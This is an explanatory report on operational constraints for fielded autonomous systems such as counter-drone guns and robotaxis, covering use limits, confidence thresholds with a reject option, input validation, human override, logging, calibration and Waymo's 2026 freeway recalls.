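# Operational constraints on fielded autonomous systems: use limits, confidence thresholds, input checks, human override and logging

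## Why do autonomous systems need rules in use as well as tests beforehand?

An autonomous system is a machine or program that carries out a task without a person approving each step. Armed forces, companies and public bodies now field many of them, including air-defence guns, drones, driverless cars and software agents. Engineers test such a system before it enters service. Operational constraints are rules that limit what it may do once it is in use, such as where it may operate, when it must hold back and who can stop it.

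*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016) splits control over an autonomous system into two abilities. Operators have to be able to predict what the system will do in the place where they use it, and to correct it when it does something else. Testing beforehand helps them predict. Rules in use help with both, because they keep the system inside the conditions where the predictions hold and limit the damage when the predictions turn out wrong.

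### Who selects the target

Terms for autonomy in weapons depend on who selects the target. The most commonly used definitions come from the U.S. Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually cited as Directive 3000.09. An autonomous weapon system, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. (An engagement is one use of force against a target.) A semi-autonomous weapon system engages only individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. A specific group could be a particular flotilla, but not a model of tank. An operator-supervised system is an autonomous system whose operator can end an engagement before the damage becomes unacceptable.

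Most public debate uses different terms. When a person is "in the loop", the machine waits for approval before continuing. When a person is "on the loop", the machine continues unless the person halts it. When a person is "out of the loop", nobody can watch the machine and intervene in time. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) applies "in the loop" to semi-autonomous weapons, "on the loop" to operator-supervised ones and "out of the loop" to autonomous ones.

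The pairing is a bit loose. The Pentagon's term "autonomous weapon system" covers both supervised and unsupervised weapons, as Human Rights Watch (2013) pointed out. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012) classes weapons as effectively out of the loop when supervision is so limited that it hardly counts. A "human in the loop" is also not an official American requirement, though many people think it is. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that the phrase never appears in the department's policy.

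The hardware doesn't determine the category either. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. The company has marketed it as having an operator on the loop, but its chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator makes the final decision on each potential target, which would make the drone semi-autonomous. A unit could switch between the two by changing a setting and a procedure, without modifying the airframe. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* would extend the definition beyond the airframe to the software that assigns targets to many drones at once.

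### A harbour with ferries and light aircraft

A ferry route crosses the water in front of a fictional naval harbour, and a civil airfield lies three kilometres inland. The navy has installed a defence system that may shoot down incoming drones. It has a radar, cameras, a receiver for the identification signals that aircraft broadcast, and a gun. One operator watches a screen and can stop the gun at any moment, so the system is operator-supervised, with a person on the loop.

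On an ordinary day the radar picks up about 200 objects, mostly gulls, boats and light aircraft. A drone flying at 40 metres a second reaches the quay 50 seconds after the radar first detects it two kilometres away. If ten arrive together, the operator has five seconds for each. A wrong shot can hit a ferry or a student pilot, and missing a drone can kill people on the base.

Real counter-drone weapons may soon reach harbours like this one faster. Vincent (2026) reports in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* that in November 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, issued corrected guidance to reform the Pentagon's historically slow approvals for buying and fielding them. If approvals do get shorter, safety will presumably depend more on what happens after fielding.

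### What a clean test record leaves open

Suppose the harbour system passed every trial on the range. The trials took place in summer, over flat water, against the drones the navy had available. Then winter comes, the ferry company buys a boat with a different radar signature, and the flying club switches to small electric aircraft. The software is unchanged, but the trials no longer represent the conditions in which it operates.

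Testing can miss failures caused by well-known conditions. When eight American F-22 fighters first deployed to the Pacific, all their onboard computer systems shut down as they crossed the international date line. Scharre cites a retired Air Force general's remarks on CNN for this story. Testing had not caught the effect of the crossing on the software. Such errors get through partly because the software is so large. Scharre gives error rates of 0.1 to 0.5 per thousand lines of code for rigorously tested software, and the F-35 fighter has more than 20 million lines. At those rates, a well-tested aircraft would still have roughly 2,000 to 10,000 errors. Most would be harmless, but nobody could identify the harmful ones in advance.

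Systems that learn from data may also give no sign that they are operating in unfamiliar conditions. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), from the advocacy group ARI, states without qualification that a targeting algorithm from one environment will produce confident but wrong outputs in another. How confident a system actually remains in a new environment has to be measured for each system. The Pentagon evidently takes the general concern seriously, since its policy calls for monitoring after fielding to catch changes in a weapon's design or surroundings that require new tests.

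An enemy is a worse problem than the weather, because an enemy searches for conditions the tests missed. Scharre lists hacking, spoofing (feeding a sensor false signals that look genuine) and behavioural hacking, in which an opponent learns how the machine behaves and exploits it. At the harbour, an attacker might fly a drone down the approach path of the civil airfield while broadcasting a light aircraft's identification signal. Test statistics give poor protection against such attacks because they average over inputs the testers chose, and an attacker doesn't choose from the same set. If one approach in ten thousand fools the system, the test results will look excellent, but an attacker who has found that approach can use it every time.

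It may also work at every other harbour with the same software, because identical copies of a program will make precisely the same mistake in the same way. Human gunners make mistakes too, but Scharre thinks it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would all make the same one in the same way.

A test can measure how often a system goes wrong, but not how much harm it does before somebody stops it. Scharre calls the amount of harm damage potential. It grows with the hazard of the task, the pace of engagements, the ammunition on board, the area within reach and the delay before a person can intervene. He compares two anti-radar weapons. The HARM, an American missile, flies for about four and a half minutes, and its crew must launch it at a known or likely radar. The Harpy, an Israeli munition, can circle for over two and a half hours, searching a wide area for radars to dive into. If both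 had the same faulty seeker, one that mistakes civilian radars for military ones, they would score the same on a bench test, but in the field the Harpy would have far more chances to find a wrong target. An unsupervised, reusable drone with several missiles could keep attacking wrong targets until it ran out of ammunition.

A supervisor can shorten the delay only by noticing and understanding the fault, and the harbour operator has at most 50 seconds to do this. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, operators took two hours and twenty minutes to discover that a pressure valve had stuck open, partly because its indicator light had also failed.

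### The rule of three

Even tests that matched real conditions perfectly would miss rare failures, because these are unlikely to occur in a limited number of test runs.

Suppose a system fails on a share *p* of trials, and each trial is independent of the others. The chance that *n* trials in a row all come out clean is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that a clean record leaves plausible, look for the *p* at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

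(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p*, so the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is *p* ≈ 3/*n*.

Statisticians call this the rule of three. It is familiar in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley, *If nothing goes wrong is everything alright?* The approximation works for samples larger than about 30, according to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*.

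If the harbour system completes 3,000 trials without a misidentification, the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/3,000, so the trials rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 1,000. The true rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000, and at 200 objects a day the higher rate would mean one misidentification every five days. A system with a true rate of 1 in 10,000 would have about a 74% chance of completing the same trials without an error, and in use it would misidentify an object about every seven weeks. Not every misidentification would end in a shot, but some could. A single failure during the trials would raise the upper bound to roughly 1 in 630.

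Driverless cars show how much testing it can take to demonstrate that a system is safe. In *Driving to Safety*, a RAND Corporation study, Kalra and Paddock calculated how far such cars would have to drive to show that they kill no more people per mile than American drivers, whose rate was 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. If there were no deaths at all, the rule of three again gives 275 million miles at 95% confidence. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Estimating the death rate to within 20% would take them about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years. A larger fleet would finish sooner, but a fleet that large would in effect already be in service, and the public would be sharing the road with it while the evidence was being collected.

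Good testers search for hard cases and run millions of trials in simulation. Both are worth doing, but a failure found by searching proves only that failure is possible. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) points out that it doesn't show whether the failure *rate* meets a required bound. Simulation supplies the missing volume of trials, but how informative a million simulated drones are depends on how faithful the simulator is.

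The bound of 1 in 1,000 also depends on the trials being independent. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, treat each decision by a car's safety monitor as an independent draw from a stable set of conditions. They concede that this is approximate at best, because successive decisions are often related. Three thousand radar sweeps of one drone on one calm afternoon are closer to a single trial than to 3,000 independent ones. A software update also weakens the evidence, because the trials tested the old version. The bound therefore holds for conditions like those of the test, and somebody has to keep the system within them.

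### Five constraints

Five kinds of rule address the risks that remain after testing. Some apply to the people who use the system, while others can constrain the machine directly, for instance through a runtime monitor, a separate and simpler component that can block a proposed action.

Intended-use limits state the tasks, targets, places, times and conditions for which people may use the system, and they guard against its use in situations that nobody tested. The harbour gun may fire at drones but not at boats, and never across the ferry channel while a ferry is in it. A limit like that depends on accurate data, so it needs input checks. If the system has the ferry's position wrong, the forbidden zone is in the wrong place.

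Confidence restrictions apply to doubtful cases inside the permitted zone. The system gives each judgement a confidence score, say 0.97 for "this is a drone", and must hold fire or ask the operator if the score is below a set threshold. The score can be badly wrong on unfamiliar input, so the threshold also needs use limits and input checks. Scharre cites 2015 work in which Anh Nguyen, Jason Yosinski and Jeff Clune got image classifiers to report more than 99.6% confidence that pictures resembling static were animals or everyday objects.

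Input validation tests whether the data reaching the system are authentic, consistent and plausible, and it is the main defence against a drone that broadcasts a light aircraft's signal. Finding a contradiction achieves little unless the system can then fall back on a safe action, such as holding fire, or on an operator with time to look.

Human override is a person's power to veto an action, abort it, take control or switch the system off. It exists to catch errors that get past every other rule, but it depends on those rules more than its reputation as the final safeguard suggests. If ten drones are inbound, the operator can make a real decision about one or two of them, and only if the confidence threshold and input checks have already singled out the doubtful ones.

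Logging means keeping a time-stamped record of what the system sensed, decided and did, and of what its operators did. The record lets people notice and explain failures that would otherwise recur. Much of what is worth recording comes from the other four constraints, including each hold, alarm and veto. Without the record, nobody can tell whether a confidence threshold of 0.97 was too low. Salako and Muhammad found that records which count failures without saying which kind they were can support dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when an assessor tries to use them cautiously. Such a log would count a shot at a student pilot and a drone that got through to the quay as one failure each, with nothing to distinguish them.

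## How are permitted and forbidden uses defined?

Intended-use limits are meant to restrict the harbour gun to conditions like those in its trials. They are hard to write because officers have to agree on what the words mean and the gun has to detect when it is about to breach a limit.

### What a limit settles in advance

According to *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a report by Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac (2021) for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), engineers give an autonomous weapon a target profile, which is a set of sensor readings that count as a target. The weapon applies force when its sensors find a match, so the person who switches it on may not know which object it will hit, where or when. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2019) said this uncertainty makes the consequences of using such weapons unpredictable.

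Use limits reduce the uncertainty in several ways. Limiting the target profile to small drones protects ferries as long as the sensors can tell the two apart. A limit on area lets an officer work out from a chart what else might be in the line of fire. A limit on duration matters because the officer's knowledge of the scene goes out of date. A ferry moving at eight metres a second covers almost a kilometre in two minutes, so a channel that was empty at activation may be occupied when the gun fires. Limits on surroundings, such as wave height and visibility, keep the sensors in conditions similar to those in the trials. Keeping civilians out of the area reduces the harm errors cause, though not how often they occur.

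Limiting the area and duration of use can greatly reduce misidentifications, as a rough calculation shows. Running all day, the harbour system judges about 200 objects and could misidentify up to 1 in 1,000, or one every five days. Suppose the navy switches it on only for four-hour alerts, and only over a sector that contains a quarter of the traffic. The system then judges about 200 × 4/24 × 1/4 ≈ 8 objects per alert, and the chance of a misidentification during an alert is at most about 1 in 120. This assumes that traffic is even through the day and that the error rate is the same everywhere, and an enemy would try to make both assumptions false.

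A cap on the number of engagements applies whatever the error rate. If a bad software update makes every gull look like a drone, a gun with a cap of twelve will fire at twelve gulls and stop. But the cap has to be high enough for a real attack, because a gun with a cap of four would let six of ten incoming drones through unopposed.

### What the law of war already requires

International humanitarian law, the rules for armed conflict, bans weapons that users can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. It also governs each use of a lawful weapon. Attackers must distinguish civilians from combatants, and must not attack if they expect civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage. They must take feasible precautions, including cancelling an attack if the target turns out not to be military. They may not treat several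 clearly separate military targets in a town as a single target. A commander who sent a munition to attack any military target anywhere in a town would probably have trouble complying with that last rule.

Boulanin and colleagues infer from these rules that users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, limit them, and trace them back to the people responsible. They conclude that using a weapon whose effects people can't sufficiently foresee would most likely be unlawful.

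The law doesn't translate this into hours or kilometres. Boulanin and colleagues list as open questions how long a weapon may operate after activation and what limits there are on where it may travel. The answers depend on what the law regulates, which is disputed. On one reading it regulates only effects, so armed forces may use any mix of people and machines as long as the expected and actual results are lawful. On the other, it also requires people to make certain judgements. A very accurate weapon could search for targets for a week under the first reading, but under the second a week may be too long even if the weapon makes no mistakes, because nobody has made a judgement about the particular attack.

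### The Red Cross proposal

The ICRC has been asking states since 2021 to settle such questions in a treaty. Under its proposal, restated in March 2026 (ICRC, 2026), states would ban autonomous weapons that are too unpredictable or that target people, and restrict all others. According to ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, the restrictions could include allowing only targets that are military by nature, limiting the duration, area and scale of use, and keeping the weapons away from civilians. People would also have to supervise the weapons, with enough time to intervene and switch them off.

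The case for banning unpredictable weapons follows fairly directly from existing law, since a user who can't foresee what a weapon will hit can't direct it at a lawful target. The ban on targeting people rests partly on the ICRC's ethical objection to leaving decisions about life and death to sensors and software. It also rests on the difficulty of identifying lawful human targets. A soldier who surrenders or is badly wounded is no longer a lawful target, and a civilian becomes one only while taking a direct part in the fighting. A target profile built on shape and heat would miss most of these distinctions. The same problem explains the phrase "military by nature". A tank is a military object wherever it is, but a lorry may become a lawful target because of the ammunition inside it, which a camera can't detect.

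People who think the law regulates only effects could object that if a machine hit fewer civilians than frightened soldiers do, a ban on machines targeting people would rule out the less harmful option. That objection depends on evidence that such a machine exists, and it doesn't address the ethical argument, which would apply even to a perfectly accurate weapon. A speaker quoted by Defense One (2021) raised a narrower doubt, asking how much human involvement the United States needs for decisions that don't kill anyone. The harbour gun is close to that case, because its targets have nobody on board.

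The ban on unpredictable weapons also lacks a threshold. The ICRC would apply it to systems whose functioning and effects people can't "sufficiently" understand, predict or explain, and most of the argument would be about what counts as sufficient. Every weapon is somewhat unpredictable, even after successful trials. Other critics may ask why a treaty is necessary when the law already applies. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, the ICRC agreed that existing rules constrain these weapons and prohibit some of them, but considered that the rules leave some humanitarian and legal questions unanswered.

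The restrictions look easier to defend than the bans, because a state can accept them on either reading of the law. They both reduce unlawful effects and keep human judgement tied to a particular attack. The ICRC believes its proposals fit current military practice. That is plausible for an air-defence gun, which fires at a few types of object within a short range, but less so for a munition that circles for hours. Even the harbour gun wouldn't meet a strict requirement that no civilians be present, since a ferry route runs past it. The navy would have to check for the ferry before each shot.

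### A use statement for the harbour

A full use statement for the harbour system could look like this. The numbers are illustrative, and a real navy would take them from its trials.

The system may fire only if all of these conditions hold:

1. The target is an uncrewed aircraft of a type that the navy used in the trials, with a wingspan under three metres.
2. The target is over water, within 1,500 metres of the quay, below 300 metres and flying towards the base.
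3. The duty officer activated the system less than four hours ago.
4. The system has engaged fewer than twelve targets since then.
5. The radar and cameras are working, visibility is over two kilometres and the waves are under one metre.
6. No boat or crewed aircraft is in the line of fire, and the shot wouldn't cross the ferry channel while a ferry is in it.
7. An operator is at the screen and the stop control works.

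Whatever its confidence score, the system must not fire at:

- people, boats or crewed aircraft
- anything over land
- an object that broadcasts an aircraft's identification signal, unless the operator has selected it as a target.

The navy needs fresh authorisation before it:

- adds a type of target, such as uncrewed boats
- moves the system to another harbour, or uses it in winter
- replaces the gun, the ammunition, the sensors or any software that detects, classifies or aims
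- raises one of the numbers above, or runs the system without an operator
- resumes use after a lasting change in local traffic, such as a new ferry.

Suppose the order had instead been "defend the port". If a speedboat heads for the pier at 40 knots, one operator would let the gun fire, and another would assume that the order was about drones. A journalist's drone hovers over the ferry terminal, which may or may not be part of the port. The order also has no time limit, so the gun could still be running next month if nobody remembers to switch it off.

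Somebody would still have to make these decisions, probably the engineer who chose the default target list months earlier, without seeing the ferry timetable. After a wrong shot, investigators would struggle to establish whether the machine had followed the order. They can check a wingspan or a distance against sensor data, but not whether a shot helped to defend the port.

However, an attacker can exploit a precise condition. Anyone who learned of condition 6 could send drones in behind the ferry. The navy could keep the statement secret and have another defence ready for those minutes, but it couldn't drop the condition without putting the passengers at risk.

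### Operational design domains

Driverless cars have had written limits of this kind for years. In California's regulations, a car's operational design domain is the set of conditions its makers designed the automated system for, including the area, road type, speed range, weather and time of day. Waymo's *Advice Letter 0004* (2026), a filing with the state's utilities regulator, contains the approved domain of the largest American robotaxi company. Within their mapped areas, Waymo's cars may drive on all types of road, at all speed limits, at any hour and in any rain or fog. The domain excludes only one kind of weather, widespread snow or ice on the road.

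Waymo can tighten these conditions for some or all of its cars at any time. A car that ends up outside them is designed to reach a "minimal risk condition", for instance by pulling over somewhere safe. A weapon can often just hold fire, but a car at full speed on a freeway has no fallback that simple.

### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

The European Union's AI Act defines the intended purpose of an AI system as the use its provider intends, including the context and conditions, as stated in the instructions, sales materials and technical documentation. A company therefore can't advertise a use and then exclude it in the manual. The Act also covers reasonably foreseeable misuse, meaning use outside the intended purpose that may result from predictable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems. If the makers of a civil drone detector know that tired guards will treat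 its alarms as proof of an attack, they have to plan for that mistake, even if the manual warns against it.

These definitions matter most for "high-risk" systems, such as some of those used in hiring, policing and critical infrastructure. Providers of these systems must manage risks throughout a system's life, control data quality, write technical documentation and give users clear instructions. They must also design the system to keep logs, allow human oversight, and be suitably accurate, robust and secure. Organisations that use the system must follow the provider's instructions.

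These rules would not bind the harbour gun, because the Act excludes systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whoever makes them. If a navy passed its drone-detection software to a civil airport, the exclusion would not cover the airport's use, and the software would have to meet whichever of the Act's rules applied to it.

Most of the high-risk duties aren't in force yet for civil systems either. They were due to start in August 2026, but an amending regulation moved the date to 2 December 2027 for the eight listed areas of use, and to August 2028 for a further group, mainly AI in regulated products. Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*, reports that the duties for the eight areas did not change. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, criticises the amendment for leaving them unchanged, arguing that the Act's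 requirements for high-risk systems are too demanding and that Brussels only delayed the problem. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

### Waymo and the closed lanes

Waymo began offering freeway rides to the public in November 2025, in the San Francisco Bay Area, Phoenix and Los Angeles, according to Fox News. The following April, Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp closure signs into planned construction zones six times. On 18 May, seven cars in the Bay Area drove between the cones marking a closed lane and entered freeway lanes with active construction. Waymo restricted freeway driving after each set of incidents, and in June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles.

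*Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which Waymo submitted to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, says that some cars failed to recognise the construction zone and others gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards. Waymo updated the software to recognise construction zones better, rank them above other hazards and slow a car when it detected that it might be in one. It also gave staff better ways to identify planned closures and help stray cars remotely. Freeway driving resumed from 25 June.

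The fix didn't work. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November, and three more on 9 November. On 5 November, three cars entered an active closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. The next day, a Waymo briefly used the shoulder as it tried to pass highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* (Potter) describes footage of an officer swerving in front of the car to slow it down.

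On 11 November California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways, calling them "an imminent hazard to public safety". The order covers Waymo's deployment and driverless-testing permits, according to *DMV Bans Waymo from California Freeways* (2026). Before the cars can return, Waymo must show that they can safely detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles, according to ABC News' *Waymo driverless cars barred from California freeways following series of troubling incidents* (2026). Waymo also paused driverless freeway rides in Phoenix, Miami and Austin, where California has no authority. Its cars kept driving on city streets, and it continued freeway testing with trained specialists behind the wheel. On 19 November Waymo filed a new recall over the closed lanes, covering 4,488 vehicles according to Rivers. It was still working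 on a remedy at the end of the month.

Waymo says the closed-lane incidents involved no injuries or collisions, and it claims 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers across its driverless miles. Both claims are compatible with the state's decision. Waymo was giving more than 450,000 rides a week in January, so eleven incidents in six weeks would barely affect an average. But the incidents put cars where people were working on foot, and they continued after a fix.

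The approved domain was little help here, because it includes freeways and doesn't mention construction. The relevant boundary was a row of cones that workers could put out at night and remove by morning. A car must detect that something is wrong before it can fall back on a minimal risk condition. Even a car that sees the cones may cross them if its software gives more weight to avoiding another hazard. Sometimes a person's gestures set the boundary. Waymo's other November recall followed a collision. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) says the car had followed an officer's directions before something temporarily obstructed the officer.

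It is often safer for people to tell the machine where the boundary is. The Phoenix closures were planned, so somebody knew about them before the cars set out. Sierra Daily News reports that California's new rules let local emergency officials declare temporary no-entry zones for driverless cars and require any car already inside to leave. A navy could likewise send its gun the ferry's position instead of relying on the camera to spot it.

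### How scope grows after fielding

Waymo's written domain included freeways in March 2025, eight months before the company began public rides on them, so this large expansion involved no change to the description of permitted roads. When a permit is that broad, the operator decides when to expand, and the regulator may learn only from later incidents whether the system was ready.

Other expansions did go back for review. In November 2025 the motor vehicle department approved a larger service area and a new vehicle for Waymo. Waymo also had to update its passenger safety plan, because the state requires an update when a change materially affects the plan. It applied to the Public Utilities Commission in January 2026, which approved the updated plan in August (CPUC, 2026).

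The permitted uses of a weapon can expand in the same gradual way. After a few quiet months, the harbour commander may want the gun to stop uncrewed boats as well. The request sounds modest because these boats are also small, fast and hostile, but on radar they may look much like jet skis, which carry people. If another navy then borrows the system for a busier port, it will be using a target list that nobody has tested in that traffic.

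Software updates are easier to overlook because the system keeps its name and permit. They can also fail to work as intended. Federal investigators are examining whether a Waymo update from late 2025 failed to stop its cars from passing school buses with flashing red lights. Claims Journal reports that most of the violations happened after the company said it had deployed the fix.

A full review of every patch would delay urgent fixes, so rules need a way to decide which changes require one. The EU's AI Act requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", meaning a change that the provider didn't plan for in the original assessment and that affects compliance or alters the intended purpose. Mills (2026) also notes in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve* that an organisation that repurposes someone else's system for a high-risk use takes on the provider's duties.

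When a weapon is changed, a reasonable test is whether the old trials still count as evidence. They do if the only change is a new font on the operator's screen, provided the warnings remain legible. Retraining the classifier invalidates them, even if only to recognise one more drone, because it can alter the classifier's judgements about everything else. New types of target and new theatres need a fresh legal review as well as new trials, since they change who might be harmed. Narrowing the limits on use should require much less review and testing. When Waymo's cars had trouble with flooded roads in 2026, the company tightened its weather restrictions while it worked on a permanent remedy, according to NHTSA.

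The conditions in which a system operates can change even if the system itself does not. For example, a flying club near a harbour could buy electric aircraft without telling the navy, and the system's software records would not show the change. Setting an expiry date on the authorisation, perhaps after a year, would at least require someone to reassess conditions in the harbour.

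## When should a system's own uncertainty restrict what it may do?

The use statement lets the harbour gun fire only at small drones. The software can only estimate from radar and camera data whether an object is one, so the navy has to choose a confidence threshold for firing.

### Deriving the threshold from the costs of error

Let *p* be the probability that an object is a hostile drone. Firing at a harmless object costs *W*, and letting a hostile drone through costs *M*. A shot is wrong with probability 1 − *p*, so firing has an expected cost of (1 − *p*)*W*. Holding fire has an expected cost of *pM*. Firing is cheaper when

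(1 − *p*)*W* < *pM*, or *p* > *W*/(*W* + *M*)

If both errors are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If the navy considers a wrong shot 99 times as bad as a missed drone, then *W* = 99*M* and the threshold is 0.99.

The confidence threshold for firing depends only on how bad a wrong shot is relative to a missed drone, so nobody has to put an absolute value on the loss of a ferry. Somebody still has to choose that ratio, and every threshold implies one even if nobody has thought about it. A threshold of 0.9, for example, implies that one wrong shot is as bad as nine missed drones.

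### Asking the operator

A system that can consult a person can decline to decide and refer the case, which researchers call the reject option. The engineer C.-K. Chow worked out when a machine should do this in research on character recognition, where a machine might pass a smudged letter to a clerk. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) gives Chow's 1970 rule for two categories. If an error counts as a loss of 1 and declining as a loss of *c*, the machine should decide only when one category has a probability above 1 − *c*. With *c* = 0.2, the threshold is 0.8.

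That version treats both errors as equally bad, which they aren't at the harbour. Let *A* be the loss from asking the operator, including the delay and the attention taken from other objects, and assume that the operator always answers correctly. Firing has a lower expected loss than asking when (1 − *p*)*W* < *A*, which means *p* > 1 − *A*/*W*. Holding fire has a lower expected loss than asking when *p* < *A*/*M*. If *W* = 99*M* and *A* = 0.2*M*, the system should fire without asking only when *p* is above 0.998, and should ask when *p* is between 0.2 and 0.998. Being able to ask an operator therefore raises the threshold for firing without asking from 0.99 to 0.998.

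A tiered rule for the harbour could look like this:

| Tier | Condition | What the system does |
|---|---|---|
| Hold | The use statement forbids the shot, or a sensor has failed | Locks the gun and alerts the operator, whatever the value of *p* |
| Engage | *p* above 0.998 | Fires unless the operator stops it |
| Ask | *p* from 0.2 to 0.998 | Shows the operator the object and waits for a decision |
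| Track only | *p* below 0.2 | Keeps the camera on the object and updates *p* |

The system loses little by asking the operator early, because the use statement allows shots only within 1,500 metres of the quay, and a drone that the radar detects at two kilometres takes 12.5 seconds to get that close. After that, the operator has at most 37.5 seconds to decide before the drone reaches the quay. If the operator doesn't answer, holding fire has the lower expected loss at any confidence below 0.99. Between 0.99 and 0.998, firing has the lower expected loss, though a navy might still prefer a rule that silence never counts as consent.

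The burden of asking, *A*, also varies. When ten drones arrive together, each question about one takes operators' time away from the other nine. As *A* rises towards 0.99*M*, the two cut-offs converge on 0.99 and the middle tier, where the system asks, disappears. Asking is also less useful if operators approve requests too readily.

### Most alarms are false when threats are rare

The *p* in these formulas has to take into account how rare hostile drones are. Suppose that 1 object in 1,000 is hostile, and that the classifier raises an alarm for 99% of hostile objects and for 1% of harmless ones. Out of 100,000 objects:

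- 100 are hostile, and 99 of them set off an alarm
- 99,900 are harmless, and 999 of them set off an alarm.

Only 99 of the 1,098 alarms, about 9%, are real. An operator who heard that the classifier was "99% accurate" might well assume that an alarm was 99% likely to be real. A gun that fired at every alarm would hit about ten harmless objects for each drone.

Engineers can build the same mistake into the software. If they train a classifier on equal numbers of drones and harmless objects, its scores will reflect a 50% starting probability that any object is hostile. A score of 0.99 then means odds of 99 to 1 before adjusting for the real traffic. At the harbour the starting odds are 1 to 999, so the correct probability is 99/(99 + 999), or 9% again.

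With those starting odds, a classifier that still caught 99% of drones would reach a true probability of 0.99 only if it raised a false alarm on no more than about 1 in 100,000 harmless objects. By the rule of three, demonstrating that rate would require testing it on about 300,000 harmless objects, or four years of harbour traffic, without a false alarm.

A second sensor helps a great deal if its errors are independent of the first's. If the radar and the camera each have the error rates above and both raise an alarm, the probability rises from 9% to about 91%. Errors that share a cause, such as a large gull that looks like a drone to both sensors, would reduce the gain.

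The share of hostile objects also changes. On a quiet day, an object that triggers a single alarm has a 9% chance of being hostile. During an attack, when half the objects might be hostile, that chance rises to 99%. A fixed cut-off on the classifier's raw score would therefore be too low in peacetime or too high in an attack.

### What calibration means and how to measure it

The derivation treats *p* as a true probability, but a real system has only a confidence score. *Machine Learning with a Reject Option* (2021), a survey, warns that Chow's rule isn't appropriate when these scores are estimated from data, as they nearly always are in practice. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) describes a partial remedy by Fumera and colleagues, who set a separate threshold for each category.

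The scores of a calibrated system match the actual share of correct judgements. If it gives 100 judgements a score of 0.8, about 80 of them should be right. To check this, engineers sort judgements into bins by score and compare each bin's average score with its accuracy. A chart of the two is called a reliability diagram, and a calibrated system's points lie on the diagonal. The usual summary is the expected calibration error (ECE), the average gap weighted by the number of judgements in each bin:

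ECE = Σ (share of judgements in the bin) × |accuracy − average score|

Suppose the harbour system gives 400 objects a score of 0.95 and gets 340 (85%) of them right. It gives another 100 a score of 0.6 and gets 60 right. The ECE is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.08, or 8%.

Modern neural networks often do worse than that before correction. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) reports an ECE of 16.53% for a 110-layer network that sorted small photographs into 100 categories, and 4.85% for an older five-layer design on the same task. Once a large network classifies nearly all its training examples correctly, it can still improve its training score by becoming more confident, but the extra confidence isn't justified on new images.

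The recommended fix, temperature scaling, divides the network's raw outputs by one number, the temperature, before a formula turns them into probabilities. Engineers choose the temperature that best fits a set of examples they kept out of training. With two categories and a temperature of 2, a score of 0.99 would fall to about 0.91. The order of the categories stays the same, so accuracy doesn't change. Temperature scaling cut the large network's calibration error from 16.53% to 1.26%.

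A low ECE still isn't enough for a weapon. A system that gave every object at the harbour a 0.001 probability of being hostile would be perfectly calibrated, but it would never fire. The ECE also averages over all scores, while the decision to fire depends only on the highest ones. To show that scores above 0.998 are wrong no more than 1 time in 500, the navy would need about 1,500 objects with such scores and no errors among them. Few real drones visit the harbour, so most of those objects would have to come from trials.

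### Why scores mislead in unfamiliar conditions

A typical classifier divides a total probability of 1 among the categories it was trained on, so its score for a category shows how well that category fits compared with the others. The score can be high even if none of them fits well. A classifier trained on drones, gulls and boats might give a flying club's new electric aircraft 0.97 for "drone" because it looks even less like a gull or a boat.

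Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, tested how well several methods of estimating uncertainty hold up when data differ from the training data. They distorted photographs in 16 ways at five levels of intensity, and also used news text and advertising data. Accuracy and calibration both got worse as the difference grew, whichever method they used. Good calibration on ordinary test data usually didn't carry over to the changed data. On the advertising data, temperature scaling gave worse probabilities than no correction. Ensembles, which average several separately trained networks, did best on most measures, and five networks gave most of the benefit.

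The problem remains in newer models. Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, added artificial cloud, sensor noise and blur to satellite and aerial images and tested 16 image models, most of them pretrained, each with a simple classifier on top. Average accuracy fell from 0.84 on clean images to 0.34 under moderate cloud and 0.15 under the heaviest. Errors are to be expected under complete cloud cover, but the models stayed overconfident when their confidence scores should have fallen with their accuracy.

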